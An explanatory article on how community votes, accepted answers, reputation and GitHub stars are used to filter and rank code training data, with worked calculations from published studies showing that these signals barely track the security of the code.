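# Community votes as quality labels for code training data: how well they track security and how they can be manipulated

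## How community voting works and how a quality label is judged

AI models that write code learn from very large collections of existing code and from discussions of code on public websites. The quality of this material varies a great deal and nobody can read all of it, so developers need a low-effort way to choose which examples a model should learn from. Many of these websites let users vote on posts, mark answers as accepted, build up reputation and bookmark projects they like. Training pipelines can turn any of these crowd signals into a quality label, which is a value used to decide whether an example stays in the training data, how much it counts, or which of two examples the model should prefer.

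Much of the research on crowd signals for code concerns Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) reports that the site's archive holds more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. GitHub, where programmers store and share whole projects, has a simpler signal, the star, which is a public bookmark on a project. A single Stack Overflow answer collects several signals from different people over many years.

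### From question to accepted answer

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a Stack Overflow question that asked for a fast and simple way to encrypt and decrypt a string in Java. The asker accepted a 2011 answer that suggested DES, an encryption method from the 1970s whose keys are so short that an attacker can try them all. Several commenters later pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 someone posted a secure answer on the same page.

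Only the asker can mark an answer as accepted, and they can mark only one per question. The mark is therefore the opinion of one person, who came to the site because they did not know the answer. Everyone else expresses a view by voting. A post's score, shown prominently next to it, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) says voting is supposed to lift good content to the top and push wrong content to the bottom. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (2009), Jon Skeet, one of the site's leading contributors, hoped that casual visitors would take the highest-voted answers as probably the best ones, but called this a reasonable rule of thumb that doesn't always work.

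In the encryption case, the secure answer started with no votes against a DES answer with a two-year lead. Votes do not expire or reset when someone edits the post. A user with 2,000 reputation points can rewrite another user's answer without review, so someone could have replaced the DES code with safe code, and the votes for DES would then have counted for the replacement. An edit could also replace safe code with insecure code and keep the votes. Stack Overflow's public data includes revision histories and vote dates, so a pipeline could match votes to versions, at least roughly, but not if it uses only the final text and score.

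### Who may vote, and what a vote is worth

Reputation is a user's running total of points. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) quotes Stack Overflow's description of it as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". A new account has one point, and an upvote on an answer earns its author 10. An upvote on a question earned only 5 for most of the 2010s, until the company raised the amount (Stack Overflow, *We're Rewarding the Question Askers*, 2019). In the company's product for workplaces, an accepted answer earns its author 15 points, according to the points table in Stack Overflow's *Reputation and Voting*.

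Under the rules in Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010), a downvote takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter. Fewer people can downvote than upvote. Stack Overflow's update for November 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2025) gave the traditional thresholds as 15 points for upvoting and 125 for downvoting. A newcomer can therefore upvote an answer that works long before they can downvote one that is dangerous.

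The asymmetry also means that an author can gain reputation from an answer with a score of 0, since ten upvotes and ten downvotes earn a net 80 points. Reputation mostly reflects how often a person has posted things that at least some people liked, on any subject. Someone can earn all of it by answering questions about screen layouts and then answer one about cryptography. The site calls anyone with at least 20,000 points a "trusted user" and lets them edit and delete other people's posts. Nobody checks what trusted users know about security, and some users inflate their totals by trading or buying votes.

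Two recent changes affect what new votes mean. In 2025 Stack Overflow introduced "free votes", which let people vote before they reach the reputation thresholds. According to the company's *Community products roadmap update November 2025* (2025), the thresholds were once a practical defence against spam and bad actors but now work against a more open platform. On 19 February 2026, the site began accepting opinion-based questions from all users, after years of closing questions that had no single right answer. An upvote on a reply to such a question may mean only that the voter agrees with it.

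The same announcement (Stack Overflow, 2026) gives a little evidence that acceptance and score can favor different answers. The site awards a badge for an answer that becomes the highest-scoring one on its page and has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored more than 10. Twenty-one users earned the badge that February. In such cases, a pipeline that selects by acceptance and one that selects by score will pick different answers.

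### A shrinking crowd and an old archive

New questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,169 in March 2014. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the monthly figure had nearly halved to 109,120. It then fell to 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports these numbers from a public query of the site's database. The query leaves out deleted questions, so the counts depend on when someone runs it. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives a figure that had shrunk to 1,175 by late October. According to Techzine, the company does not regard the number of questions as a good measure of the site, but that number is at least relevant to the supply of new votes.

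Votes are harder to track. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* cites a 2023 analysis by Ayhan Fuat Çelik, a machine learning engineer, who found a clear fall in votes as well as in page views, visits and questions. The steepest part of the drop in questions came later, and voting is unlikely to have recovered since.

Askers may also be accepting answers less often. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller sister site for blockchain developers, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The share of answered questions that reached closure (roughly, those whose asker accepted an answer) fell by 19.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by another 5 by 2025. Users with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022.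 The decline in closure began years before AI assistants arrived, so they cannot explain it. Because many askers never return to accept an answer, a missing acceptance mark is weak evidence against one.

The mix of questions has also changed. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Findings about votes on beginner questions from 2012 may therefore not apply to posts from 2026.

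Posts from 2026 hardly matter for a training set, though, because at September's rate a full year of new questions would add only about 0.05% to the archive. Stack Overflow scores today almost entirely reflect votes cast years ago, based on what people knew then. Fischer and colleagues looked at 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 and found that four relied on version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Researchers broke that version only later, so the voters had made no mistake, but a model that learns from their votes today would learn the obsolete version.

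### What insecure code looks like

Insecure code can work as intended and still contain a known weakness that an attacker could use. Encrypted connections are a clear example. When a Java program connects to a bank's server over TLS, the server sends a certificate, a file that links the server's name to its encryption key and is signed by an organisation the program already trusts. The program checks the certificate before it sends anything private. If the check fails, Java ends the connection and reports an error.

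The check often fails for innocent reasons. A developer's test server, for instance, may use a certificate that the developer generated without any outside authority. The developer sees the error, pastes it into Stack Overflow and asks how to get rid of it. A common answer swaps Java's certificate check for a custom one whose central method has nothing in it:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
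```

In Java, this method should raise an error when a certificate is bad. An empty method never raises one, so it accepts every certificate, including one made by an attacker on the same wireless network. The attacker can pose as the bank, read the password and pass the traffic along to the real server so that nothing looks wrong. To the asker, the answer seems completely successful because the error is gone and the page loads. The connection is still encrypted, but anyone could be at the other end.

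Fischer and colleagues think such answers collect votes because the code is short and clears the connection error. The safe alternative has to load the right certificate and verify the server against it, which takes longer to write and gives the asker more chances to get stuck.

Whether code counts as secure also depends on when it is judged and by which criteria. The 2019 study treated TLS 1.1 as acceptable, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) deprecated that version in 2021, so a few of the study's "secure" answers might be judged insecure now.

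### What a voter may mean

An honest upvote on the empty certificate check can give a training pipeline no information about safety. The voter often means that the code worked, which anyone can find out by running it, or may mean that the explanation was clear. In *Why is voting important?*, written for its workplace product, Stack Overflow asks users to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear, so safety would have to count as part of "useful".

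Part of an answer's score has little to do with its content. An early answer has more time to collect votes and is there while the question is new and people are looking at it. Position on the page, the author's reputation and the votes already visible also influence later voters, so an early lead tends to grow.

A vote can also mean that the code is safe, but only if the voter knows enough to judge. Ordinary use doesn't help, because a program with a broken certificate check runs the same as one with a working check until somebody attacks it. The score adds all these motives into one number, and no later processing can fully separate them. The acceptance mark is narrower, since it records only that the answer solved the problem as the asker saw it, which in the certificate case was the error message.

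### Testing a label against security

Researchers can measure whether a crowd signal works as a security label if an expert has judged the answers independently of the votes. In a hypothetical example, an expert reads 1,000 answers and finds 600 secure and 400 insecure. The base rate, the share of secure answers before any filtering, is 60%. A developer then keeps only answers with a score of at least 5, which leaves 300 secure answers and 160 insecure ones.

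Of the 460 answers that remain, 65% are secure, only slightly more than the 60% the developer would have had by keeping every answer or picking answers at random. The filter also discarded half of the secure code.

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the filter separately from the base rate. It is the share of secure answers that pass, divided by the share of insecure answers that pass: here 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25. A ratio of 1 means that the filter does nothing for security, and a ratio below 1 means that it concentrates insecure code. The ratio acts on the odds, the number of secure answers for each insecure one:

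odds after filtering = odds before filtering × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds become 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875, which again gives 65% secure. If the filter works equally well on a topic where only 30% of answers are secure, the share rises to about 35%, and most of the answers the developer keeps are still insecure. To get from 60% to 95% secure, the developer would need a filter with a likelihood ratio of nearly 13.

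Statistical significance measures how easily chance alone could have produced the difference. With 1,000 answers, a gap between 50% and 40% gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would count as highly significant in most journals. With 100 answers and the same percentages, the p-value is about 0.33, even though the filter is equally weak in both cases. Effect size measures the difference itself, and the likelihood ratio is one way to express it. Once the sample is big enough to estimate effect size, it matters far more than the p-value to a developer choosing a filter.

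Real counts can go through the same arithmetic. Fischer and colleagues labelled 1,429 Java answers by hand, 785 secure and 644 insecure. Askers had accepted 297 of the secure answers and 239 of the insecure ones, or 37.8% and 37.1%. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, and sampling error allows for anything between roughly 0.9 and 1.2. Keeping only accepted answers would have moved the share of secure code from 54.9% to 55.4%. (The base rate belongs to this sample, which consists of answers whose code also turned up elsewhere on the site in near-identical form. It is not a figure for Stack Overflow as a whole.)

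The study used Cliff's delta to compare secure and insecure answers on signals with no natural cut-off, such as reputation. If one secure and one insecure answer are repeatedly drawn at random, Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the secure answer has the higher value minus the share in which the insecure one does. It runs from −1 to 1, and the study treats absolute values below 0.147 as negligible. Users who posted secure answers had significantly higher reputation (p = 0.02), but the delta was only 0.07. Ignoring ties, choosing the answer whose poster has the higher reputation would pick the secure one 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

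When a pipeline uses votes to choose the better of two answers to the same question, the relevant measure is how often the higher-scoring answer is also the safer one, counted over pages that have both safe and unsafe answers. None of the measures above quite fits this use. The pooled figures compare answers across questions, and a busy question brings more votes to all its answers, good or bad.

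## How votes, accepted answers and stars enter training data

A vote affects a model only if a developer writes a rule that uses it. Published pipelines contain four kinds of rule. A cut-off drops everything below a certain count. Ordering and weighting keep the material but change its position in the training data or its influence on training. Pairing matches two answers to the same question and labels one as better. A developer can also train a small classifier on highly voted posts and use it to select other text that nobody voted on.

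### Cut-offs

The best-known cut-off comes from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. They wanted pages that people had filtered, but filtering them by hand would have cost too much, so they used pages linked from Reddit posts with "at least 3 karma" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*). Karma here means the post's score, not the user's total. Reddit starts each post at 1, so a score of 3 needs only two more upvotes than downvotes.

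Radford and colleagues took the score as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Reddit users voted on the link, but the training set included the page it led to, so a link to a Stack Overflow question could bring in answers that no Reddit user had looked at. According to *WebText Background* from OpenWebText2, an open project that rebuilt the dataset, the collection covered Reddit posts up to December 2017. OpenAI then removed duplicates, Wikipedia and non-English pages.

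*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) is an open dataset for training language models. It contains at most the top three answers to each question on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, and only answers with at least three upvotes. Filtering individual answers ties votes much more closely to the text that the model learns from, but it can also remove a safe answer with two votes and keep an unsafe one with forty.

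The obvious count to use for whole projects is the number of GitHub stars. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trains models for software engineering, built one dataset from 4 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in the 10,000 most-starred repositories. A second dataset, for Python, reached far beyond the most popular projects, with 6 million pull requests from about 740,000 repositories.

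A star is a less precise signal than a vote on an answer. People who star a project may have read its front page or tried the program, but few will have read all of its code. A minimum star count still treats every file in the repository alike, which could include a test script that turns off certificate checks.

### Order and weight

Meta included data from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites in the training set for its first LLaMA model (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). It sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest vote score but did not drop low-scoring answers.

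Sorting answers by score provides only a weak quality label. A language model learns by predicting each piece of text from the text before it, and it still trains on the low-scoring answers. But the top answer always comes directly after the question, so the model should learn to continue a question with something that resembles a top answer. The acceptance mark doesn't affect the order, so in the certificate example, the answer the asker chose may come second or fifth.

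A pipeline can also repeat higher-scored data. *Apertus* (2025), an open model, sampled such data twice in the last stage of pretraining, using scores from automated quality ratings. A developer could use votes instead, but most published methods that use the size of a vote lead apply it to pairs of answers.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair records which of two answers is better. Developers use many such pairs to train a preference model, which assigns each answer a number, r. The usual formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

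P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the preference model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the preferred one, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the preference model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Developers can then train a second model to produce output that the preference model scores higher. A Stack Overflow vote from 2012 can therefore influence a model that has never trained on the answer that received the vote.

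Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described how Anthropic made such pairs from Stack Exchange. They first gave each answer a grade:

grade = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with negative votes gets a grade of −1 instead. (The "upvotes" in the formula must be net votes, since a plain count of upvotes cannot be negative.)

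Suppose the question about the certificate error has three answers. Answer A, which the asker accepted, is the empty certificate check. Answer B loads the right certificate and verifies the server. Answer C does not compile.

| Answer | Net votes | Accepted | log₂(1 + votes) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, empty check | 40 | yes | 5.36 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| B, safe code | 44 | no | 5.49 | 5 |
| C, broken code | −2 | no | not used | −1 |

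The pipeline samples two answers with different grades and skips the question if no such pair exists. For this question, the pair could be A over B, A over C or B over C. If all three are equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that the preference model will learn from this question to rank the empty check above the safe code, even though the safe code has more votes.

The acceptance mark causes this result because it raises the grade as much as doubling (1 + votes) would. That equals 41 more votes for answer A but only one more for an answer with no votes. The logarithm also flattens large differences, so every answer with between 22 and 44 net votes gets a 5 before the acceptance bonus. Answers with 0, 1 and 2 votes get grades of 0, 1 and 2, so single votes matter most on pages that few people visit.

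Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs in this way. They made another 1.1 million from Reddit by comparing comment threads that differed only in the last comment and labelling the one with more upvotes as better. The Reddit threads came from a hand-picked list of communities, one of them about programming. They converted the rankings into good-or-bad labels and used the data for an early stage of training, before training on a smaller set of more specific human preferences.

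Four years later, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University and Alibaba's Qwen group, used a simpler rule that adds one upvote to an answer's score if the asker accepted it. In the example, answer A gets 41 and answer B gets 44, so B is labeled the better answer. The two pipelines can give opposite labels to the same pair with the same votes because they give different weight to the asker's acceptance.

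WorldPM does not require a minimum vote lead for its preference pairs. Wang and colleagues worried that a difference of one vote might mean little, so they sorted pairs into four groups by the size of the lead, from 1–2 votes to 11 or more, and trained on each group separately. The groups produced similar results on general benchmarks. This is some reason to keep pairs with small leads for general preference training, but the study's safety benchmarks concern harmful requests, not security weaknesses in otherwise useful code.

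The full dataset had about 15 million pairs, all from Stack Exchange, where most questions have only one answer and so can't supply a pair. The Qwen team also used the resulting model as the starting point for a preference model in its internal training pipeline, then trained that preference model further on the team's own preference data. This is a rare published case in recent years of a major developer using forum votes this way.

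### How much a lead should count

A plain preference label treats a lead of 44 to 40 in the same way as a lead of 400 to 4. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tried to preserve some of the difference. The team, at Microsoft Research, started with 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, each with at least one pair of answers in which the higher had 30% more upvotes than the lower. The preference model then had to separate the two answers in a pair by a margin:

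margin = log₁₀(votes for the better answer / votes for the worse answer)

A lead of 100 votes to 10 requires a margin of 1, while a lead of 44 to 40 requires only 0.04. Once the model reaches the margin for a pair of answers, that pair has no further effect on training. Rosset and colleagues acknowledged that votes are noisy, and votes supplied only one of their six kinds of training signal. For another, they paired a sound answer with a copy that they had an AI model fill with errors.

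Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, turned the votes into a probability. If the two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the target for the first one is:

target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c represents a prior belief that the answers are equally good. With c = 1, votes of 101 to 9 give a target of 0.91, votes of 14 to 9 give 0.60, and votes of 15 to 14 give 0.52. A larger c reduces the effect of the votes, so with c = 10 the target for 14 to 9 falls to 0.56.

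Cho and colleagues built this target into direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs without a separate preference model. An ordinary label sets the probability that the first answer is better to 1, so training can keep widening the gap between the answers without limit. With a target of 0.91, the fit is best at a gap of about 2.3 on the scale of r and gets worse if training widens the gap further.

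The target for the safe answer B against the empty check A is 45/86, or 0.52, which is almost a tie. Of the other two methods, one labels A as better and the other labels B as better.

The VPO target looks more precise than the votes justify. The formula treats 84 votes as if 84 people had each compared A with B and picked one. On a real forum, a visitor can upvote both, and people who voted before B appeared could not have compared the two. More votes also make the target more extreme, regardless of what the voters were judging. If the empty check had 400 votes and the safe answer had 100, the target would be 0.80 in favor of the empty check.

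### Correcting for early answers

None of these formulas accounts for the extra time older answers have had to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, addresses this by including a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was not posted first.

Suppose that one comment appears at noon and another at three o'clock. If the noon comment leads by 50 to 20, three extra hours of readers might explain its lead, so the pair is useless for this purpose. If the three o'clock comment leads by 50 to 20, it has overtaken the other in less time, and the dataset labels it as better. (One line in the dataset's description has the rule the wrong way round, but the explanation and the data fields both fit this version.)

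Each post must also have a score of at least 10, and each comment a score of at least 2. The resulting dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 communities, on subjects from baking to legal advice. None of the 18 is specifically about programming, but a successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, draws on Stack Exchange as well as Reddit.

The timing rule could help with security corrections, which are often posted after an insecure answer has already collected votes. In the encryption case, if the older DES answer still had the higher score, the Anthropic and Qwen rules could label it as better, whereas the timing rule would discard the pair. If the secure answer had outscored the DES answer, the timing rule would keep the pair and label it correctly. But the rule works against security when the unsafe answer is the later one. If an answer with an empty certificate check is posted after a careful answer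 and outscores it, the rule would keep the pair as good evidence that people prefer the empty check, and they may well prefer it even though it is unsafe.

Accounting for timing also doesn't remove the influence of visible scores on later voters. The Stanford group warns that its labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. It adds that the labels are meant to reflect helpfulness, so the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

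### A classifier trained on highly voted posts

Almost no web pages have votes that a pipeline could use. *DataComp-LM* (2024), an open project for comparing training datasets, got around this by training a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them labelled as good. The good half combined OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-written instructions and responses, with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The other half was a random sample of web pages.

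*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) adds that each question in the Reddit half of the recipe came with its highest-karma answer. The developers trained fastText, a fast and simple text classifier, to tell the good documents from the random ones. They then used it to score a huge collection of web pages and kept the top 10%. The resulting dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

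The votes have less influence here than the recipe suggests. The bad examples were random web pages rather than Reddit answers with low scores, so the classifier learned to separate Reddit explanations and AI-written responses from the rest of the web, not popular answers from unpopular ones. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the features that raise a page's score the most, including "Why", "Answer:", "ELI5" (the community's abbreviation) and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they add to a post. These are mostly signs of format, and a page with all of them can still be wrong.

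This filter affects code indirectly. DataComp-LM trained its larger model partly on StarCoder, a separate collection of code that did not go through the filter, but programming tutorials and discussions on ordinary web pages did. Votes on simple explanations of everyday subjects therefore had a small influence on which programming pages the model learned from.

Other developers have reused the classifier or its output. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier, trained on synthetic text and on documents that an AI model had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared the same mix of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations with the pipeline's own data as the source of a classifier's good examples. Apertus used DCLM-Edu, a more strictly filtered version of the DataComp-LM dataset. The selected pages do not include the original Reddit scores,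 so a developer who later finds that some of those votes were bad cannot simply subtract them.

### What open pipelines do now

WebText, The Pile, the first LLaMA and Anthropic's formula are old by the standards of this field. The open pipelines of 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they use votes or stars. daVinci-Dev chose the repositories for one of its datasets by star ranking, and WorldPM builds preference pairs from votes. Other developers select code without any community ratings.

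*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) keeps a repository if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same repository, or 10% for Ruby, where such links are harder to detect. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) finds web pages about code with a classifier whose 500,000 positive examples came from software package documentation. These are reasonable ways to find real software and useful technical text, but they don't test security. A repository whose files import each other can still contain code that accepts every certificate without checking it.

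Many developers also start from code that someone else has already filtered. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) was trained on NVIDIA code collections that had gone through "quality filtering", removal of duplicates and balancing between programming languages. *EngGPT2* (2026) relied on its datasets' creators for quality scores and filtering instead of building its own cleaning pipeline. A phrase like "quality filtering" doesn't show whether stars or votes were used. Finding out requires tracing each dataset back to the people who first chose its contents, and a cut-off they picked years ago may still apply.

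These documents are good evidence of where crowd signals enter a pipeline, but they cannot show how much insecure code gets through. They give neither the share of code that is insecure before filtering nor how likely the filter is to keep secure code relative to insecure code.

The leading closed laboratories do not publish the rules they use to select training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use votes or stars to select data for their current models, or how much weight they give them. OpenAI's description of WebText is seven years old and Anthropic's formula is five years old, so neither is evidence of what the companies do in 2026. Some developers release a model's weights but not its training data. *DataComp-LM* lists Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2 as examples.

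## Hand-labelled security answers compared by votes, acceptance and reputation

In 2019, Fischer and colleagues labelled 1,429 Java answers by hand to find out whether programmers can rely on votes, acceptance marks and reputation when they copy code. They did not test a training filter, but we can use their counts to estimate how much insecure code several filters based on these signals would have let through.

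### How the researchers chose and labelled the answers

The team searched more than 40 million posts by topic tag, then used a program that recognises calls to security libraries. This left 25,855 pieces of code, which was too many to read, so they kept the 8,690 that had a near-identical copy elsewhere in the collection and read every one. Almost two thirds had nothing to do with security. The rest came from the 1,429 answers.

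The team labelled answers using a list of known mistakes in five areas. An answer counted as insecure if any of its labelled code made one of these mistakes, and as secure if it used a security library and made none. An answer labelled secure could still be unsafe to use because of problems not on the list.

| Area | Example of a listed mistake | Insecure answers | Mean score, secure | Mean score, insecure | p-value for score |
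|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (SSL/TLS) | Accepting every certificate | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | Writing the key into the code | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | An RSA key under 2,048 bits | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing (computing a fixed-length fingerprint of data) | Using MD5 for login credentials | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
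| Random numbers | Starting from a fixed value | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All answers | | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

The topic of a question predicted the security of its answers much better than votes, acceptance or reputation did. Of the 505 answers about encrypted connections, 355 were insecure, while nearly all the answers about public-key encryption were secure.

### Why the average score is misleading

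In the bottom row of the table, insecure answers had almost three times the average score of secure ones, but the test found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It ranks all 1,429 answers from lowest to highest and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The top answer counts the same whether it has 1,000 votes or 100, as long as it still ranks first. An average, by contrast, depends heavily on the largest scores. Both results can be true if a few insecure answers have very high scores and the rest score much like the secure ones. Among the 644 insecure answers, a dozen with about 490 votes each would be enough to raise the average from 5 to 14. The paper gives no medians, so the real number of such answers is unknown.

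The sample is also large enough that, by the usual formula for sampling error, Cliff's delta for score should lie within about 0.06 of zero. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure answer would therefore have the higher score between 47% and 53% of the time, ignoring ties.

For a typical answer in this sample, score carries almost no information about security in either direction, so it would be wrong to conclude that voters prefer insecure code or that a developer could improve a dataset by inverting the votes. Random numbers was the only one of the five areas with a significant result, but that doesn't change the conclusion. The area supplied about 2% of the answers, and five tests on pure noise would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower almost a fifth of the time.

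The insecure answers must include more of the extremely high scores, since the average scores of secure and insecure answers differ but their ranks don't. A low cut-off such as The Pile's three upvotes probably does very little to improve security, while a cut-off of several hundred votes could leave a mostly insecure collection. The study didn't report how many answers of each kind passed any given score, so neither effect can be calculated.

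### What three filters would have done

The study's published counts can be used to calculate results for acceptance, for reputation and for a rule that weights each answer by its score. The results below come from those calculations and do not appear in the paper.

| Rule | Secure share afterwards | Secure answers kept | Insecure answers kept | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.9% | 785 | 644 | 1 |
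| Keep accepted answers | 55.4% | 297 | 239 | 1.02 |
| Keep authors with at least 20,000 reputation | 65.9% | 137 | 71 | 1.58 |
| Keep everything, weighted by score | 30.3% | 785 | 644 | 0.36 |

Keeping only accepted answers would raise the share of secure code by half a percentage point but discard 62% of the secure code. Security isn't a reason for a developer to prefer accepted answers, though there might be others, such as a better chance that the code runs.

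The reputation filter does better, but it discards more than 80% of the secure answers, and a third of the answers it keeps are still insecure. The counts are also in some doubt. The paper's results section gives 71 insecure answers out of 208 by trusted users, while the introduction gives 26 out of 72, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The table uses the larger count because it fits the abstract's figure of 34%. With the smaller count, the secure share would be 64% and the filter would discard 94% of the secure answers. Sampling error would then allow for a ratio anywhere between about 0.9 and 2.3, so the filter might have no effect on the secure share.

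Even the gain from the larger count may have little to do with expertise in security. Reputation did not differ significantly between users who posted secure answers and users who posted insecure ones in any of the five areas. On encrypted connections, users who posted insecure answers had a slightly higher average reputation (15,695 against 14,447). The filter may work partly because highly reputable users answer fewer questions in the worst area. Leaving out every answer about encrypted connections would raise the secure share to 67% and keep about four fifths of the secure answers. This crude rule matches the reputation filter's secure share and loses far fewer secure answers, but it would leave a coding model with no examples of encrypted connections.

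The researchers also describe an Android expert with 17,700 points, in the top 2% of the site, who had posted nine insecure pieces of code. Seven used an outdated version of TLS and two accepted every certificate. The user's profile gave no sign of bad intent.

Weighting by score is the only one of the three rules that makes the collection much worse. If a pipeline repeats each answer in proportion to its score, the average scores act like a likelihood ratio:

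weighted odds = odds by count × (mean score of secure answers / mean score of insecure answers)

This gives a secure-to-insecure ratio of 1.22 × 5/14 = 0.44, or about 70% insecure, up from 45%. The paper rounds its averages to whole numbers, so the true figure could be from 67% to 73%. For encrypted connections alone, the insecure share would rise from 70% to about 86%.

The popular answers hardly affect the rank test, but they dominate this calculation. An answer with 500 votes would appear in training 100 times as often as one with 5. Taking the logarithm of the votes first, as Anthropic did when it graded answers for preference pairs, would reduce that ratio to about 3.5. GPT-2's WebText, The Pile and LLaMA used cut-offs or sorting rather than raw weights, so the 70% figure illustrates the risk of a possible design and doesn't estimate what those datasets contain.

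### An earlier study found slightly lower scores for insecure answers

Two years earlier, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) had found the opposite in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, with a mean score of 4.8 for secure answers and 4.4 for insecure ones. The paper reports no significance test for this small difference. Weighting answers by score would multiply the odds of secure code by 1.09 in this sample, compared with 0.36 in the later one.

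The two studies looked at quite different code. The 2017 study took Android posts from March 2016 and searched for copies of their code in 1.3 million apps from Google's app store. It compared scores for code that had turned up in apps, which the 2019 paper gives as a reason a broader sample was needed. App developers had already chosen this code, and votes may have influenced their choice. Among the insecure answers, the quarter that appeared in the most apps had a mean score of 7.2, compared with 6.4 for the quarter that appeared in the fewest.

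The two studies also labelled code differently. The 2017 team called code insecure only if it was definitely vulnerable. They did not count SHA-1, an ageing hash function, because they considered it poor practice that an attacker could not easily exploit. On the 2019 list, using SHA-1 for digital signatures or login credentials is a mistake. This difference is one reason the insecure share was 31% of distinct pieces of answer code in the earlier study and 45% of answers in the later one.

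The 2017 averages are also inconsistent. Insecure answers with a security warning had a mean score of 15.5, and those without one had 6.2. The mean for all insecure answers should therefore fall between those two numbers, but the paper gives 4.4. The figures must describe different sets of answers, and the paper doesn't explain how the sets differ. The 2019 comparison is better evidence about scores because it has a broader sample and a proper test.

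The earlier study is more useful as evidence about insecure code in questions, which answer votes can't filter out. The most widespread insecure code it found, in 180,388 apps, was an empty certificate check that matched code in a question. (A match doesn't prove that the app's developer copied it from Stack Overflow.) Askers often paste in their own faulty code. A model trained on questions together with their best answers also learns from the askers' code, however carefully the answers were selected.

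In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) also found that most of the weaknesses in 3,426 threads about encryption in Java were already in the question. The accepted answer introduced a new weakness in 234 threads, or about 14% of those with an accepted answer. An answer can fix the error the asker reported but leave a weak key in the code.

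### How much the labels depend on rules and dates

Firouzi and Ghafari also read 400 of these threads by hand, checked the question and any accepted answer against 13 rules, and found at least one violation in 82% of the threads. Their sample deliberately favored recent and high-scoring threads, so this isn't a rate for the whole site. The sample does allow another rough test of acceptance. Violations appeared in 209 of the 251 threads with an accepted answer (83%) and in 118 of the 149 without an accepted answer (79%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and threads with an accepted answer also had more code that could contain a violation.

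Much of the 82% comes from one strict rule, which counts every use of CBC as a risk. CBC is a common way to apply a cipher to messages longer than one block. It can be safe for a file on a disk, but an attacker who can send altered messages to a server may be able to exploit it. Firouzi and Ghafari couldn't tell where each piece of code would run, so they flagged every use, and found CBC in 164 threads, more than any other violation. The 2019 list has no such rule for ordinary encryption, so an answer that uses CBC with a good key and a random starting value would be secure by that list but insecure by Firouzi and Ghafari's rule.

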